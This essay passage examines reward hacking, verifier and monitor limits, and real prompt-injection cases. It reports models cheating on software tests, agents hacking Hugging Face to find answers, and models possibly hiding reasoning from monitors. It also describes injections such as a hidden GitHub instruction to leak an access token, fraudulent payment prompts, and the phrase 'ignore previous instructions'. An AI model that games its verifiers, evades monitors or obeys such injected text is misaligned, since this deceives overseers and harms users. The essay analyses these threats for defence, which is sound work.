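If reward hacking increased with capability, each generation of models would be a stronger attacker on its own verifiers. Some of the evidence suggests this is happening. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, restricting access lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 by 4.3 and Opus 4.8 by 9.1, all at their highest settings. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its suite of software tasks.

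Other results show no such trend. At the same setting, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points in Cursor's comparison and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. Rogero cites one benchmark on which stronger models cheated more, except for Claude models, and another on which stronger models cheated less. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated more than both of its successors. The institute concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

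Gray Swan's results support that view, since some of the strongest models cheated least and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. But the tracker only covers Gray Swan's own scenarios, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere. Jain warns that this could distort evaluations in ways that stricter test environments won't fix.

A model's capability probably affects how it cheats more clearly than how often. In one of Rogero's examples, a simulated boat circled to collect points instead of finishing a race. At the other extreme, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for answers to a test. A more capable model has more ways to get past a verifier, but whether it uses them seems to depend on its training, the difficulty of the task and what else it can try.

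### Better verifiers and their limits

The most direct remedy is a stronger verifier. In the rubric experiments, the strong judge greatly reduced false credits but couldn't correct the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of stronger models compare the model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

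About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. Listing what a medical answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, so even a more careful judge would still be applying an incomplete rubric.

Developers can also change how much each verdict pays. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to say whether a program was correct or buggy. If a model said a program was correct, it earned a reward $b$ without any check. If it said the program was buggy, it earned a reward $r$ only when it supplied an input on which the program failed. With a success rate $p$ at finding such inputs, the honest answer about a buggy program pays more on average when

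$$p\,r>b$$

One of their models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$. Runs above this threshold generally stayed honest, and most runs well below it collapsed into calling buggy programs correct. But setting $r$ too high caused the opposite error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, both code models they tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

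Another approach is to block exploits, but much like adding ring positions to KataGo's training, this covers only the ones developers know about. Rogero recounts that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub commands that agents used to find answers, the agents tried others. Blocking an exploit still helps, as the lower scores under Cursor's restrictions show.

### Audits and monitors

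An audit provides independent information about whether accepted answers are correct, which the training records lack. Moya and colleagues added audits to their digit experiment and used the results to steer training away from wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The model got 97.2% of test problems right when they audited every accepted answer, 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, and 2.2% without audits.

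This worked with so few audits because the model had essentially one hack to unlearn, and each audit gave the true answer. Real training may involve many hacks, some of them rare. If 1% of answers are audited at random, the model will on average use a kind of hack about 100 times before an audit catches it. The auditor must also know the right answer, which is hard to arrange for tasks people can't judge themselves.

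Developers can also audit the verifier before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sets of good and bad explanations and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse one higher. That rate, together with whether the verifier tended to score too high or too low, predicted which kind of failure would follow. But the audit required an exact measure of quality, and someone had to think of testing padded explanations.

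Monitors that read a model's work can also miss cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, searched past test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it warned that its tool could have missed others. The AI Security Institute found that neither asking a model about its conduct nor reading its reasoning caught every case. Rogero also warns that if developers build such a monitor into the reward, the model may learn to hide its reasoning while continuing to hack. The monitor would then become another verifier for the model to exploit.

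The FAR AI essay therefore recommends designs that tolerate some exploitation. Developers can keep a monitor's findings out of the training signal, so that training doesn't reward the main system for evading the monitor. They can use several helpers that work in different ways, because an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. This protection is limited, since exploits often transfer between models, and the two judges in the rubric study made the same kinds of mistake. Developers can also return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the corrected helper. The helper then has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick, which is easier than never being fooled.

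### Exact checks at the time of use

For some tasks, people can check each answer exactly before relying on it. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

People could accept this result without trusting Claude's training. Claude may have gaps like KataGo's, and it may have learned bad habits from faulty verifiers, but the proof checker would have rejected a proof with an invalid step. People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, which is much less work than checking the proof.

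This protection can stop wrong answers, but it can't help a model that fails to find a proof. The check must also be stricter than the one used in training, or at least different from it. If a coding model has learned to pass a set of tests without solving the task, running the same tests before release won't reveal the problem. For most software and nearly all medical advice, nobody has written a complete formal definition of a correct answer.

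A Go engine can't use this remedy mid-game. The rules determine exactly who has won, but only at the end, after KataGo has already lost the ring of stones it left undefended. Proving earlier that a move is safe would require searching every important continuation.

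## How much does it matter if few attackers optimize against deployed systems?

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and no one is known to have used the pass attack or the ring attack against it in the next three years. Anyone could have looked for them, since the engine is free to download. The attacks became known only after a research team used more than 2,000 GPU-days to train programs to find them.

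One could conclude that these weaknesses are real but unimportant. People who use KataGo to review their games don't set ring traps for it, so for them the engine is as good as its average results suggest. By the same reasoning, a language model that fails only on inputs that someone has deliberately searched for is fine for nearly everyone, and developers should work on the mistakes ordinary users run into.

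Experience in computer security offers some support for the idea that few attackers optimize against deployed systems. Much of the research on attacking machine learning uses gradients, which show which changes to an input increase the model's error fastest. Computing them exactly requires access to the numbers inside the model. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients", and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they couldn't identify one who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see inside these programs and usually can't test inputs on them, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly.

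This evidence is weaker than it looks. Attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet about their methods. And someone who can get in with a simple trick has no need for a harder one, so the popularity of simple tricks doesn't mean systems are safe. The ring attack didn't use KataGo's gradients either, and the people who later copied it didn't need any access to the network.

Employers hire people despite their blind spots, but those blind spots differ from person to person. If a trick fools one clerk in a hundred, a company with 1,000 clerks has about ten who would fall for it. If the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, a trick that reliably fools the model works on all of them. If the model is downloadable, an attacker can also rehearse on a private copy ten thousand times, which a con artist can't do with a clerk.

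### The share of opponents who use the exploit

Suppose an engine wins 99% of its ordinary games but only 3% of games against opponents who use the exploit. The first figure is an assumption, and the second is about what the original KataGo managed against the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits. If a share $q$ of opponents use the exploit, the engine's overall win rate is

$$W(q)=0.99(1-q)+0.03q=0.99-0.96q$$

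| Opponents who use the exploit | Overall win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 25% | 75.0% |
| 51% | 50.0% |

The engine's win rate falls by one percentage point when $q$, the share of opponents who use the exploit, reaches $0.01/0.96$, or about 1.04%. The engine still wins most of its games until about half of its opponents use the exploit.

By the same formula, removing the weakness entirely would raise the overall win rate by $0.96q$. If the same effort could instead raise the ordinary win rate from 99% to 99.5%, fixing the weakness would be better only when more than about 0.5% of opponents exploited it. Between 2019 and 2022, the known share was zero, so a developer who cared only about average results was right to work on ordinary play.

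These calculations assume that all losses are equally bad and that the share of hostile opponents stays fixed. Both assumptions are reasonable for casual games of Go but poor for an AI agent that can spend money or delete files.

### When one loss outweighs many successes

An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day has an excellent record if each request has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Its average success rate is 99.9999%. Over a year, though, the chance of at least one disaster is

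$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{365{,}000}\approx 31\%$$

If the disaster can be undone, the company pays for the repair and carries on. Past successes don't make up for an irreversible disaster, which may also prevent any future successes.

A company can compare the benefits and losses directly. Suppose each ordinary task earns a benefit $b$, each attacked task earns nothing, and an attack succeeds with probability $s$ and costs $L$ when it does. Using the agent is worthwhile on average as long as the share of attacked tasks stays below

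$$q^*=\frac{b}{b+sL}$$

If an agent earns a company $1 on each ordinary task, half of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs $20, the company breaks even when about 9% of tasks are attacks. If each successful attack costs $1 million, it breaks even at two attacks per million tasks. This calculation overstates how many attacks the company can tolerate if the loss would bankrupt it, because it offsets the loss with future earnings that the company would never receive.

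The programmer Simon Willison makes a similar point about filters that try to detect prompt injections. He considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless for security, because an attacker looks for attacks that still work and needs only one to steal private data.

An imperfect defense is still useful when each failure does little harm, as with a filter that blocks 99% of attempts to make a shopping assistant recommend the wrong toaster. Developers can also reduce the harm from each failure by keeping backups, limiting payments or requiring a person to approve any step that can't be reversed. These measures reduce $L$ without making the model more robust, so the company can tolerate a larger share of attacks succeeding.

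### An attack has to be discovered only once

The share of hostile opponents depends on what they can gain. Let $F$ be the cost of discovering an attack, $N$ the number of times people use it, $c$ the cost of each use, $s$ its success rate and $G$ the gain from a success. The attack pays when

$$\frac{F}{N}+c<sG$$

If a GPU-day costs $50, training the cyclic adversary cost about $110,000, which is a rough estimate of $F$ in Go. Nobody would spend that much to win one casual game, but over 100,000 uses it comes to about $1.10 per use, and people who learn the attack from published games pay nothing for its discovery.

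KataGo's years without a known exploit are weak evidence about systems that control something valuable, because beating a free Go program earns an attacker almost nothing, so $G$ was close to zero. The history does partly support the objection, since it suggests that people can know about a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Wu already knew that engines misjudged rings, but apparently nobody turned that knowledge into a reliable way to win.

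After the researchers published the attack, other people could copy it without a computer's help and use it on other engines. Even if the objection's estimate of how many opponents use an exploit is accurate at first, it can therefore be far too low a month later.

AI is also making attacks easier to find. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, already finds prompt injections that people miss, although OpenAI built it for defense. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools to use against AI agents. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026). The teams' demonstrations are evidence of how easily people can find attacks, but not of how often criminals use them.

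When weaknesses are easier to find, defenders benefit too, because a developer can find one before attackers do and train the model to resist it. Users benefit only when they switch to the improved version. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for everyone at once, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep using an old attack for as long as enough people run the old version.

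### Hostile text in real use

Attackers who use prompt injection often have to leave their text in public and wait for an agent to read it, so researchers can look for it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.2 billion web addresses in an archive from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

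Most of these injections were not attempts at theft. The most common template in the study is an instruction for the AI to return random numbers. Website owners or operators placed about 81% of the injections in the archive. Across the whole collection, which also drew on two other search services, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation.

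The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections. The highest success rate was 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Attacks that researchers adapt to a particular defense succeed far more often in the laboratory, so these low rates may reflect careless attackers more than secure models.

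Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning several versions of the same web archive. The injections it found included pranks, instructions for summarizing a page accurately, attempts to promote a business and traps for unwanted bots. One trap sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

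However, detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple in a year. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is reducing the cost of attacking them. Google sells AI agents and has a security business to promote, but its scan found little evidence of a wave of skilled attacks so far.

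Both scans began with known phrases, so they would tend to miss an attacker who tested many wordings and chose one that didn't resemble an ordinary injection. The objection is that such attackers are rare, which the scans can't measure well. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, avoided the problem of wording by looking for hidden text. They studied GitHub, a website where programmers store code, report bugs and propose changes. Many projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, often with permission to alter the project or run commands. GitHub doesn't display text marked as an HTML comment, but an agent usually receives it.

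A search of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments found 2,281 pieces of hidden text written for AI. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and most of the rest restricted agents or told them how to write. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. If attacks were spread randomly across items, a project that received 10,000 items a year would be attacked about once every 330 years on average.

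Attackers choose their targets deliberately. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that a project's maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated jobs. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the writers of those attacks had studied how the project worked. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report containing hidden instructions with the project for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The instructions were addressed to the project's agent for finding duplicate reports. They cited an invented "maintenance verification mode" and directed the agent to run a command that would copy a secret access token, disguise it and store it where a later step might reveal it.

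Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks to five models in a setting where the attacks could do no harm. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed HTML comments before the models read the text, none of the attacks succeeded. This supports the view that simple defenses are enough against today's typical attacker, but an attacker who knew about this defense could put the instructions in visible text. The researchers wouldn't have counted such an attack, because they searched these items only for HTML comments.

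Security vendors report more deliberate crime, though they also sell protection against it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns documented by the vendor Zscaler. In one, attackers used a fake page of software documentation to instruct coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license key with cryptocurrency. In the other, they imitated a cryptocurrency service's site and hid text on it instructing agents to treat it as the real one. The attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find both sites.

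Zscaler tested 26 models with its own agent, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two accepted the imitation service as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison. These are a vendor's results on its own test system, and they don't measure how many real users lost money.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another vendor, Forcepoint, found the same injection templates on several websites. Forcepoint took this as a sign of organized tools but did not find a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates are weak evidence of organization, because people copy pranks as well as attacks. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, and the one containing a request for random numbers appeared on 373 hosts.

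### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used the company's AI, among other tools, to get in. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Binance's account of the five months before the theft.

In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

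On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes, they emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and then moved on to others. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

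Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the use of the victim's AI was the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". His company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand this attack, but Binance's account supports him on this point.

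The theft is poor evidence that criminals exploit hidden weaknesses in models. The published accounts describe attackers using the AI tool from a computer they had taken over, and don't describe any input designed to make the tool fail. A tool can help a thief by doing what it would do for the employee whose computer the thief controls, and better training on unusual inputs wouldn't prevent that.

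The case does show that a high average success rate can mean little for a defender, because attackers need only one success. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the October theft is the only one it failed to stop, it stopped 98% of them. In its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance promised to cover all the losses. By November 3, it and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, so even this loss was partly reversible.

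### Four settings with different attackers

The objection is strongest when the users are trusted. If employees use a model to summarize documents that their own company wrote, almost nobody is trying to make it fail, and its average accuracy on such documents is the right thing to measure. That changes when the model reads email or websites, because outsiders can then write part of its input. It also changes when someone takes over a trusted user's computer, as the Binance theft illustrates.

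When a service is open to the public, even a tiny share of its users can be a large number of people. If a service has 100 million users and one in 100,000 seriously tries to break its rules, that is 1,000 attackers, and any of them can publish what works. Many of their successes do little harm, such as tricking a chatbot into insulting them, but an attacker who gets help with a weapon endangers others. For requests that dangerous, a developer has to care about the worst case even if nearly all users are honest.

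Competition between AI agents is the closest parallel to the Go experiments. Suppose a store trains its sales agent on the profit it makes from negotiations, and most customers use the same popular shopping agent. Training would reinforce any tactic that got a higher price from that shopping agent, including nonsense that no person would fall for. The store would have trained an adversary without intending to, and the shopping agent's good results against earlier sellers wouldn't protect its users.

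Ordinary businesses already have reasons to interfere with one another's agents. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and local data. The company called the prompts part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop sending them. A developer who prepared only for criminals would not have expected such prompts from a large, established company.

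The objection that few people optimize against deployed systems doesn't apply when one model grades or trains another, because the developer is then optimizing the second model against the first, as in the training runs with the weak medical judge.

Some researchers still think this setting is manageable without a very robust grader. They argue that the grader needs to be accurate only on the kinds of answers the model currently gives, and that people can keep correcting it as those answers change. Developers can also penalize the model for answering too differently from how it did at the start of training, which limits how many unfamiliar answers the grader has to score. On this view, a fragile grader mainly makes training less efficient, because people have to correct it more.

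Others reply that the model could need far more extra corrections than people can supply. People can keep up if each correction fixes a whole class of mistakes, but if each fixes only a narrow variant, as often happened with KataGo's rings, the number needed could grow much faster than the supply. The problem would be worse on tasks where the model is supposed to surpass people, since it would need more training and people would find its answers harder to judge. Some also worry that a bad habit rewarded early might survive later corrections by becoming harder to notice.

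### Does a system's own planning act as an adversary?

Alignment researchers also disagree about whether it takes an outside attacker to exploit a finished system's flaws. An AI that plans proposes actions and scores the results it expects. If some of the scores are wrong, searching for the highest one might lead the system to actions it has scored wrongly.

Suppose a drug-design program proposes molecules, predicts how well each will work and keeps the one with the best prediction. Its predictions are good for most molecules but far too high for one odd class, which makes up one in 10,000 of the possibilities. If the program evaluates 100 molecules at random, it has about a 1% chance of including one from that class. If it evaluates 100,000, it almost certainly includes one and picks it. A more thorough search therefore makes the error more likely to decide the outcome, even without an attacker.

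Researchers who regard planning as an adversary expect a scoring method to fail in more general systems too if it is reliable only when nobody optimizes against it, because planning optimizes against it constantly. They worry less about a language model that only imitates what a person would write next, since it isn't choosing among many plans by their scores.

Critics answer that training would also shape which plans a capable system thinks of, so it wouldn't consider possibilities at random. A system trained to find useful drugs would have learned to study diseases and improve on known treatments, because that had worked before. It would have no reason to look for molecules that make its own predictions wrong, just as a person who wants to be healthy doesn't look for a thermometer that always shows a normal temperature. Critics add that if a system is trying to get around its safety measures,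 its developers have already made a serious mistake that stronger measures may not fix.

The reply is that a deployed system will meet situations unlike those in training, where a habit of avoiding bad plans may fail for the same reason the scoring does. The habit would protect the system only if it carried over to new situations better than the scoring, and it isn't clear why it would. The critics argue that ordinary errors in new situations are a smaller problem than a search aimed at finding errors, and that a system can keep learning from the ordinary ones. They don't claim that either the habit or the scoring will carry over perfectly.

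How much these errors matter therefore depends largely on which plans the system considers and how much an error can inflate a plan's score. KataGo offers some evidence for the critics. Its value network overrates rings, but rings whose safety is in doubt seem to be rare unless an opponent sets out to create them. The policy network mostly suggests familiar moves, and if the engine already estimates its chance of winning at 99%, misjudging a position can raise that estimate by at most one percentage point. An agent that scores its plans by expected profit has no such limit, so a single large error could make a bad plan score higher than every good one.
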